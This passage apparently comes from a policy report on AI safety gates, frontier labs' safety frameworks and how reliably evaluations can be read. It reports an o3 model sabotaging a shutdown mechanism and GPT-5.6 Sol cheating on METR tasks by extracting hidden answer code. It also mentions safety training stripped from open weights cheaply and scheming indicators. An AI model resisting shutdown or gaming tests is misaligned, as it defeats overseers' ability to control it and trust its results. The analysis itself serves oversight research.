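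The scheme's weak point is that it treats declared purpose as an indicator of danger. A system offered for operational use in aviation or finance goes into Tier 3 however limited it is, and no other axis can lower its tier. A modest program for scheduling aircraft maintenance could therefore face the same access rules as a frontier model. Better testing would not remove this false alarm, because it comes from the design of the indicator.

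The scheme also lacks a pause. Above Tier 3 there is a separate capability ceiling, beyond which nobody should build or deploy a system, so the rule goes straight from vetted access to prohibition. Toh and Jain point out that any pause depends on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once the developer publishes them, other people hold copies that it cannot monitor, update or withdraw, so a gate can only stop later releases. Researchers have removed the safety training from one openly published model for under $200 in computing costs.

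Abaluck proposes that an outside body run several AI evaluators with read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would forecast the probability of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company carried on as planned. A gate based on these forecasts could close before a model acquires a dangerous capability, whereas capability tests can detect one only afterward.

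Each forecast must be as precise as a betting contract. In one example, the condition is that OpenAI gives the public access to a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people anywhere in the world by June 2029, with the model as a substantial contributing cause. This detail makes the forecasts much less vague than phrases like "meaningful assistance", but it doesn't make them accurate, and Abaluck wants them checked against human forecasters before anyone relies on them.

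A rule fixed in advance would reduce the forecasts to one headline figure, possibly the highest probability. The maximum behaves differently with probabilities than with ratings. Suppose the evaluators give three unrelated disasters a 4 percent chance each. The headline figure would be 4 percent, so a gate set to close at 10 percent would stay open, even though the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5 percent. The maximum also treats a 4 percent chance of a million deaths like a 4 percent chance of human extinction. Setting separate cut-points for each disaster and taking the highest resulting tier would fix the second problem. The rule would also need a limit on the combined probability to fix the first.

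Abaluck leaves the thresholds for later work, except to say that a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would require immediate action. The proposal also doesn't settle what to do when the evaluators disagree. With five evaluators, using the most pessimistic rating would let one badly calibrated model stop the company, while using the median would ignore two models that had detected a real danger.

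The exit condition is the best-developed part of the scheme. Work may resume once the forecast risk has fallen for a fixed period, and people could carry out an extensive audit in the meantime. The forecast must assume that work resumes. If it instead assumed that the pause continued, the forecast risk would drop as soon as work stopped, the pause would end, and the risk would return.

Companies would have a reason to hide information from the evaluator models. Abaluck would therefore keep the choice of models secret, use models from different sources to make collusion less likely, and audit whether companies have handed over everything. Penalties for deliberate concealment would include criminal liability and loss of permission to train or deploy frontier models. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run on sealed computers and output only probabilities and a confidential explanation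 for the regulator.

### One indicator, or several conditions together

A proposal to halt when METR's 50 percent time horizon passes two months relies on a single indicator. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. With one indicator, a 5 percent false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent instead of growing to 22.6 percent, as it does with the five-indicator gate. But METR's tasks are mostly software work, so the results reveal little about whether a model could help with biological weapons. Measuring a two-month horizon directly would also require tasks that take skilled people about 350 working hours each.

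OpenAI proposed another general measure on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they would use perplexity alongside other evaluations to set common benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

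perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower figure. Companies could compare results only if they used the same test text and the same units, because models divide text into pieces of different sizes.

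Perplexity measures progress and has no direct connection to any particular harm, so the proposal adds a second condition. Before building more powerful systems, developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient, and the first threshold would be whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The gate would close only when capability is high and monitoring is inadequate. Campos and colleagues pair their risk and control thresholds in the same way.

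Unlike worst-of rules, rules that require several conditions reduce false alarms but miss more dangerous systems. If the gate closes only when all n indicators raise an alarm, and their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate is aⁿ and the chance of catching a dangerous system is (1 − m)ⁿ. With the earlier rates of 5 percent for false alarms and 50 percent for misses, requiring two alarms cuts false alarms to 0.25 percent but catches only a quarter of dangerous systems. Requiring five catches 3 percent. Such a rule is a very poor way to cope with unreliable tests of separate dangers.

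It makes more sense when an attacker must succeed at several steps to cause the harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into six stages: choosing an agent, acquiring it, enhancing it, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. The chance that the attack succeeds is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. If acquisition succeeds 2 percent of the time and the other five stages 50 percent each, the attack succeeds about 0.06 percent of the time. A model that made success at choosing an agent certain would only double that chance. A model that made all five of the other stages certain would raise it only to 2 percent, because acquisition would still be as difficult as before.

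A worst-of rule, which acts on the worst rating at any stage, would therefore raise alarms over abilities that add little danger by themselves. But waiting until every stage is rated high could miss a real risk, because an attacker may have several ways through the hardest stage. If there are three independent ways to acquire the agent, each with a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 5.9 percent. Anterola and colleagues also note that laboratory automation and biological design tools are eroding the practical barriers. If a rule relies on one stage being difficult, evaluators must keep measuring that stage, and Anterola and colleagues found no accepted test for delivery.

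Meta's framework of February 2025 applied this reasoning to whole threat scenarios. A model reached the critical level if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario that could end in catastrophe and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta would then stop development. A model that gave significant help without enabling the whole scenario was high risk, and Meta would not release it. The framework required several conditions within each scenario but took the worst result across scenarios. This division is sensible, but the word "uniquely" creates a large exception, because a model might not qualify, however dangerous it is, if another company's model already enables the same attack.

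The warning levels from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also depend partly on combinations of seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal competently, and gradual drift from intended behaviour. At level 0 nobody has observed any of them. At level 1 they occur only in research, such as a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator. Level 3 covers consistent patterns across deployments, or two indicators in the same system. At level 5, control has broken down and harm is occurring at scale.

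The description of Level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. Only semicolons separate the items, so it is unclear whether one is enough or all are required. If one is enough, a single laboratory test that turned up three indicators would put the world at "severe". If all are required, the world could not reach that level until people had been harmed. Someone who wanted to delay a pause could choose the second reading.

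Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level applies now, but they report that all seven indicators have appeared in both research and deployed systems, which seems to rule out levels 0 and 1. They attach no actions to the levels and plan to address mitigation in later publications. The scale mostly describes the state of AI in general, so a gate for a particular model would have to adapt it. They also warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, which would be too late for a gate on release.

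### Why "High" at one company is not "High" at another

The frameworks use similar words for thresholds that depend on different things. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording used by the three companies below as of July 2026.

| Company | Cyber threshold | Lower biological threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
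| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Anthropic | None; it dropped the category in February 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with catastrophic potential |

OpenAI defines its cyber threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by how much harm would follow. A model that can attack a company's network without help may meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, for instance if few criminals can get access to it. Neither of the other companies has an equivalent of Critical, OpenAI's level above High. The definition of Critical contains several conditions. One way of reaching it requires a model to develop working attacks of every severity, against many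 well-defended critical systems, with no human intervention.

The burden of proof varies too. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic likewise declared its lower biological threshold provisionally crossed for Claude Opus 4. A "High" rating can therefore mean either that tests demonstrated a danger or that they failed to rule it out, and anyone comparing two ratings needs to know which. Agreeing on a threshold's wording may not settle a rating either. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that a literal reading of its upper biological threshold would cover many existing models, and said it would probably revise the wording.

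Two models from that month show the difference in practice. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in cyber, which led to deployment safeguards and a vetted-access programme. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, the model completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 with the same computing budget. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview was substantially more capable on this test. Ten attempts each are weak evidence for a ranking, since two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about one time in nine. However, both models were clearly able to complete the attack, and Anthropic's policy, unlike OpenAI's, had no cyber threshold.

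To put such thresholds on one scale, Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm each model would add in a year:

added harm = s × Σ(N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀)

For each type of attack, N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage from a success. The subscript 1 means with AI, and 0 means without it. The factor s adjusts for exposure and equals 1 when the public can use the model through the developer's servers. It is lower with vetted access and can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the weights.

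Estimated damage from a model at the level of Mythos Preview with public access is about $68 billion a year. The target is to stay below $1 billion, the damage figure in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, though the law applies that figure to a single incident rather than a year. To meet the target, restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level. Only internal use clearly met it.

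The inputs are mostly the authors' own assumptions, scaled to an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year (plausible range $100 billion to $1 trillion). At the low end, the added harm would still be nearly $14 billion. The inputs also leave out AI's help to defenders. Removing all the added harm from common attacks such as phishing, where defensive AI is probably strongest, would leave about $18 billion of it. The model is too speculative to set a precise cut-point, but it shows why a capability rating without a release condition is incomplete.

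Under their proposed common floor for cyber, a model would trigger stronger safeguards once it completes the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, regardless of the dollar estimate. To avoid relying on a single lucky attempt, the rule requires the lower end of an exact confidence interval for that rate to be above zero. The computing budget, test setup and number of attempts would be fixed in advance. Fixing the budget matters because models got up to 59 percent further with ten times as much computing.

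That safeguard doesn't work as intended. The lower end of this type of interval is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so one lucky attempt is still enough. The number of attempts matters more. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing all ten attempts, and it would take 59 attempts to reduce that chance to 5 percent. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5 percent would protect against luck, but it would take three successes in ten, so GPT-5.5's two would fall short.

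For biology, Anterola and colleagues could not set a floor. They say a model would have to raise the chance of a successful attack by some agreed factor, perhaps two, with the improvement concentrated in acquisition, preparation and delivery. The companies' wording is closest in this field, but nobody has produced the stage-by-stage estimates needed to apply the rule. For automated AI research, the proposed floor is a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. By the time anyone could confirm that, the field would have made 15 months of ordinary progress, so a gate would need an earlier warning sign.

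These floors would let an auditor compare two companies within one field, and each company could still adopt stricter thresholds. They don't supply the common scale that a worst-of rule needs across fields, because the cyber model uses dollars, the biological model uses casualties, and the research floor uses speed. California's law partly links dollars to casualties, since its definition of catastrophic risk covers either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. But the proposed biological floor concerns far larger attacks, and the law has no equivalent threshold for faster research.

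## Audits of what published safety frameworks commit their authors to

Outsiders can hold a company only to the gates it has published. Three studies since 2025 have closely examined companies' published safety frameworks. One compares the frameworks with risk management in older industries, another examines which parts of OpenAI's framework its leaders could set aside, and the third examines what happens when companies rewrite their commitments.

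### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. A score of 0 percent means that the framework doesn't mention the practice, and 100 percent means that it meets the highest standard. Commitments worded as "may consider" scored lower than those worded as "will". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two more reviewed the scores. The team published the quotation and reasoning behind each score so that others could dispute it.

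The totals range from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 percent and a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best-scoring text on every criterion would reach 51 percent, so companies could assemble much stronger frameworks from promises already made. The 51 percent figure may make the industry look slightly better than it is, because on 24 of the 65 criteria the best score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers, and strict promises are easy to make for a company whose models may never reach the threshold.

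One criterion is whether a company has a clear policy of putting development on hold when it can't achieve the required safeguards. Four companies scored 50 percent, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. Even the better frameworks have gaps. OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical level but doesn't say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. In its policy at the time, Anthropic promised to pause training but used softer wording for deployment. Meta would stop only if its model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

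The overall scores reflect very little of this, because the criterion carries only about 3 percent of the total weight (a fifth of 65 percent of a quarter). A company that went from no pause policy to a perfect one would gain about three points.

The frameworks do better on procedure. Nine of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for describing how the company decides whether to go ahead. But eight scored 10 percent or less on numerical capability thresholds, and none scored above 10 percent on numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get past a model's refusals.

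All of these scores measure what companies have written, so a careful company with a short document scores badly, and one that ignores its well-written framework scores well. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of a company departing from its framework, because it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public report on a model's tests, after promising to share evaluation results. Their method also gives a company credit for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch anything. Readers can learn from a framework whether a company promised to stop and on what terms, but they have to look at the company's conduct to learn whether it would.

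### What OpenAI's leadership may set aside

OpenAI's 2025 framework had the second-highest score in that audit. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) read the same document and reached the conclusion stated in their paper's title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

Coggins and colleagues used affordance theory, which describes what an object makes easy, difficult or impossible for particular people. They labelled each passage of the policy by how strongly it pushes someone towards an action or away from it. "Demand" and "refuse" apply only to what nobody can work around. "Request", "encourage" and "discourage" leave a way round, and "allow" is neutral. They applied the labels to three actors: the chief executive (or their designee), an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

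They found no demands in the framework. Using a Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk, they judged that the framework requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in three more. In the other 18, it only allows evaluation. The chief executive appoints the advisory group, decides what resources the work receives, and may reject the group's recommendations or act without consulting it. The board's committee can review and reverse these decisions but isn't required to review them, so this counts only as a request. The strongest labels in their tables appear only once, where the framework protects management by refusing to let the advisory group block leadership decisions.

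The method partly determines this result. Coggins and colleagues stress that the framework is physically just a PDF file, but by that reasoning no voluntary policy could require anything, however strict its wording. They did not systematically examine the surrounding law, and California now fines large developers that break their own frameworks. They also say that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with medium capabilities, mainly because the company deleted the low and medium levels. Removing a label that had never triggered extra safeguards looks closer to allowing release than to encouraging it.

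Neither objection undermines the finding about the chief executive, which matters more for a gate than the other two findings. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 percent for having an advisory committee and 50 percent for that committee's ability to challenge management. Both scores are reasonable, and both are compatible with one person being able to open the gate at any level unless the board steps in. A rule that names who reads the result must therefore also specify who can overrule that person and what happens if the overseer says nothing.

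### Changes that readers never hear about

A company can change even a firm commitment when it revises its framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared versions of seven companies' frameworks to see how many changes a reader could learn about from the company's own announcement. The study covers twelve pairs of consecutive versions and 710 commitments. It counts any statement binding the company to a practice as a commitment, from "must" down to "may".

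Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new text and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it, then listed the new ones. A change was material if it altered the scope of the commitment, its threshold, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Each material change was then checked against the company's changelog, marked-up copy or announcement. It was announced if someone who read only that account would learn that this commitment had moved in this direction, partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment or its type but not what had happened to it, and silent otherwise. This gives two rates:

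strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / material changes

lenient rate = silent / material changes

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. The strict rate is therefore 64 percent and the lenient rate 30 percent. For about a third of the changes, a reader would learn that something in the area had moved and would have to find the rest by comparing the texts.

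| Company and revision | Before | After | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | Deploy only if the model is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty | General acceptance criteria for each risk, with a margin of security | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind, February to September 2025 | A model "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | A model "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | That it had "sharpened" its definitions |
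| Anthropic, September 2023 to October 2024 | Pause scaling or delay deployment whenever safety procedures fall behind | Act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels | Nothing about this change |

xAI's old threshold was very lax, since a model could lie almost half the time and pass. But anyone could have run the test and checked the result, and nobody can do that with general criteria. Google DeepMind lost its number as well, and the missing "can" may matter more. Under the old wording the threshold covered a model able to speed up research. Under the new wording the model must already have done so, which turns a warning into a record of something that has happened.

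Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75 percent) were weakened, removed or moved elsewhere. That share falls to slightly under half if the 173 entirely new commitments also count as changes. Companies were also less open about weakenings on the strict measure, which classes 70 percent of them as silent, against 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure the figures are 33 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies seem to describe weakenings vaguely more often than they omit them.

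The strict rate is more robust than the lenient rate. Re-examining disputed cases lowered the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent, but the strict rate only from 67 to 64. Counting by section of a document instead of by commitment does lower the strict rate to 49 percent, though. Zhu was the only human coder and used Anthropic's Claude models for the first pass and the reliability checks. Two further Claude models agreed closely with the final codes on whether a change was material, but much less on whether the company had announced it.

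A company can get around a gate without manipulating any test by silently revising its framework. If its model is about to cross a cut-point, the company can publish a version with a higher cut-point, or with no number at all, and still comply fully with its current text. An auditor who has only that text will take the new cut-point as the standard.

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 came out in July, and according to a rating that Stelling and colleagues cite, its results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, published in August, omitted them, so Grok 4 could no longer be said to exceed xAI's thresholds. The draft wasn't yet binding, and there is no evidence that the test results prompted the change. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file of its framework with one that no longer covered models that only matched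 the most capable existing ones, but it kept the same version number.

California requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new text with a justification within thirty days, and the European code requires a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy both with a sentence about refined procedures. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67 percent for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but the rates show no sign of improvement. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction so that readers can check the list against the text. For a tiered gate, someone other than the developer should also keep the old versions. Anthropic publishes a changelog for a separate compliance document, but it has withdrawn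 the three earlier versions, so nobody can check the changelog against them.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, made 86 material changes, the most of any revision in the study. It also removed the company's pledge to pause on its own.

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model required the ASL-3 security standard (the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels), Anthropic would not train another model as capable unless that standard was in place. It would monitor models during training, and if one reached that level it would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" and established that the standard was sufficient. This commitment was a small gate with an indicator, an action and an exit condition, which are most of the parts a gate needs.

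The corresponding passage in version 3.0 applies when Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". In that case, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

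Whether Anthropic pauses now depends on its competitors' progress as well as on how dangerous the model is. Anthropic needs clear evidence that it is ahead to enter a pause, but only has to stop believing so to leave one. Because competitors keep their progress secret, Anthropic will often lack clear evidence even when it is ahead, and that uncertainty favours continuing. Losing the lead is also unrelated to safety, so training could resume on a model that is no less dangerous than when it was paused, because another company had caught up.

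Anthropic announced the change publicly, saying that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher safety levels so that it could adopt "more realistic unilateral commitments" that would be difficult but still achievable in the current environment. It said it would keep mapping the risks it thought the whole industry had to address together. The new policy separates what Anthropic promises to do from what it recommends for everyone. Zhu classifies the loss of the pause as announced, and Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's explanation as an example of how a company can change its framework openly.

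The rest of the revision was harder to follow. The announcement ran to about 14,000 words, yet it did not disclose 58 of the 86 material changes on the strict measure, or 27 on the lenient one. Version 3.0 replaced the old test schedule, which was triggered by growth in computing power as well as by elapsed time, with reports every three to six months. The old schedule had been the only one to score 100 percent for frequency. The announcement gives the new interval but does not mention that the computing trigger has gone, and a schedule based only on the calendar can miss a sudden jump. Anthropic's overall score of 34 percent therefore applies to a policy that it has since replaced.

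Four more versions had appeared by July 2026, each with a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu traced the first, version 3.1, in full and found five material changes. Four weakened a commitment and one added something new. Version 3.4 changed the threshold for automated AI research.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards in that area. Under the clause, which Coggins and colleagues quote, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has arisen and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

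These conditions are stricter than a bare right to match the competition, but they tie the minimum standard to the least careful company. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI's scored 8, and a rival released a comparable system whose safeguards scored 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. If every other developer had the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above the rival's.

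The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it may be weakest when it matters most, once a dangerous system is already freely available. A second system then adds less danger than the first, so a company can argue that its own contribution is small. How much less depends on whether the second system is more capable, cheaper or easier to obtain, and the framework leaves that assessment to OpenAI. Outsiders could easily verify the public acknowledgement, but they would struggle to verify that OpenAI's safeguards were still the stronger, because no common scale for safeguards exists.

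In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had none, reasoning that its own addition to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it weigh its risk against what competitors have already released. Such a clause gives a worst-of gate an extra input that can only lower the rating.

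OpenAI's version is still the better model for an exception. OpenAI included it before anyone needed it, announced it in the changelog, and must make a public statement to use it. Anthropic's clause in version 3.0 does not itself require a public statement, so a pause could end, or never begin, because of a private judgement about a rival.

### The case for flexible wording

Developers can reasonably reply that they are writing rules for abilities no model yet has, and that a company that fixes its thresholds and safeguards years ahead may fix the wrong ones. Loose wording lets it respond to a danger nobody foresaw, or drop a test that no longer measures anything useful. Stelling and colleagues accept that such wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn. They also report an argument, made in connection with version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, that overly rigid commitments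 can distort risk assessment. For example, if a rating of 3 automatically stops the company's most important project, everyone involved in the rating has a reason to give a 2 instead.

That last point counts against letting developers rate themselves at least as much as against fixed actions. The argument from unforeseen dangers also supports only the freedom to add an indicator, close the gate at a lower score or stop for a reason that isn't on the list. It doesn't justify letting a company continue when an indicator it did foresee has reached the level it chose in advance. A rule can let the developer tighten it immediately but loosen it only after notice and with outside approval. If a threshold turns out to be badly set, the developer would then have to show this to someone else before passing the gate.

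The frameworks do little to prepare for unforeseen risks. No company scored above 10 percent for committing to search for kinds of risk it hadn't already listed. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a dedicated programme for identifying new categories of danger and described its list as almost certainly incomplete, but the 2025 version scored zero on this criterion.

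## Tests of how reliably indicators can be read and how they can be gamed

Even if nobody rewrites a framework, it still depends on test results, and careful testers can get very different results from the same AI model. Much of the difference comes from honest choices about how to run and score a test. A developer that wants a particular rating can make the same choices with that rating in mind.

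### One model, three time horizons

The proposed halt at two months uses METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length means how long the work takes a person, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR derives the horizon from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

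In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same test software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but this time it also calculated the horizon after excluding them and after counting them as successes. The last column below applies invented cut-points of 8, 40 and 170 hours, roughly a day, a week and a month of human work.

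| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 2 |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | 3 |

On the ladder described earlier, the same test runs could therefore lead to release with monitoring, restricted access or a pause. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the top of the interval for that estimate is nearly 900 times the bottom. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was less than five times the bottom.

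Counting cheating as failure assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a model that took a shortcut couldn't have done the work. Counting it as success credits the model with engineering skill for finding the answers. A gate could avoid both mistakes by including the cheating rate in the alignment rating and treating the time horizon as unknown whenever cheating is common. Under a worst-of rule, frequent cheating could then close the gate by itself.

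METR still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This seems reasonable, but a rule based only on the time horizon couldn't have produced that judgement. The trend is also least reliable as evidence about a model that departs from it, the kind a gate most needs to catch.

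### One model, two scores on the same day

A model's score can vary widely without any cheating. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's Astra model on a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Each score came from a different harness, the software that presents the tasks to a model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness, which keeps only the notes that the model chooses to carry forward. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The higher score cost about $19,000 to produce, and the lower one about $26,000.

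Astra's score also depended on how much reasoning testers allowed. On the standard harness, it scored 17.5 percent at the low setting, 38.6 percent at medium and 62.7 percent at the maximum. With no reasoning, it scored 35.2 percent, about twice its score at the low setting, so testers can't assume that less reasoning always gives a lower score.

Although these games don't measure a danger, a rule could use them as an indicator of general ability. With cut-points at 25, 50 and 75 percent, Astra would be rated 0, 1 or 2 on the standard harness, depending on the reasoning setting, and 3 on the other harness.

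OpenAI had already found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. Reports of Astra's launch nevertheless compared its 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent from the standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, which is still a large gap.

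ARC Prize now reports both results because they serve different purposes. Comparing models fairly requires testing each with the same harness. A gate should use the highest score testers can get with any practical harness, since customers and attackers can use whichever harness works better.

### Biological and chemical thresholds

Karnofsky described the ideal test of whether AI helps with biological weapons as a comparison between novices who have an AI model and novices who don't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison using harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on the tasks alone. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading AI models with their safety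 filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. A rule might give biology a score of 2 if a model doubles the chance of success, the factor that Anterola and colleagues tentatively suggest. Mid-2025 models would then score below 2, perhaps 0, on a face-value reading, but 2 on a fail-safe reading.

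The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rate they saw in the group without AI, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results suggest the models helped modestly. For 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. A post hoc analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, though its interval (0.74 to 2.62) also includes no effect.

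Hong and colleagues warn against treating this as a worst-case estimate, since better tools or more practised users might get more out of a model. A gate that depended on a trial like this would also be based on results from the previous generation of models. The paper appeared six months after the trial ended, and two of the companies had released newer models during the trial.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a test based on written plans instead of laboratory work. Researchers from Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in fictional scenarios. Some participants had an unreleased AI model, and others had only a search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

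Gupta and colleagues fixed several criteria beforehand. The main one, "material uplift", requires a statistically significant improvement of at least 10 percent of the scoring scale, both when people write a new plan with the model and when they use it to revise an old one. A model meets another criterion if experts rate its instruction as expert-level in at least 10 percent of the assisted plans. The team counts a model as having crossed the threshold only if it meets all the criteria.

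All four fields met the expert-level criterion, with shares from 19 percent in biology to 69 percent in chemistry. Only the radiological field showed material uplift. If the rule had used expert-level instruction alone, this model could have received a 2 in biology and chemistry, but both fields stay below the threshold under the full framework. The overall level would have been the same either way, because the radiological field met every criterion. Amazon then added training and filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

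The framework could miss a real danger because it requires every criterion to be met at once. The chemistry case nearly tested this, since the model's help with the non-technical side of revised plans approached the threshold for material uplift. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would have worked. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests caution about such estimates, because models that did very well on written biology tests made little measurable difference in the laboratory.

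### Judging incidents with a flowchart

The ladder's rating for security and incidents relies on judgement more than on scores. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed a flowchart of eight criteria and applied it to ten incidents to see how well a set of written criteria guides that judgement. The flowchart's three possible outcomes were escalation to international coordination (five incidents), an alert (two) and discarding the incident (three).

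The flowchart worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. It worked poorly for harm spread thinly over many people. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but hardly any of their conversations would count as a severe incident on their own. The flowchart caught this case only because one criterion groups related incidents together.

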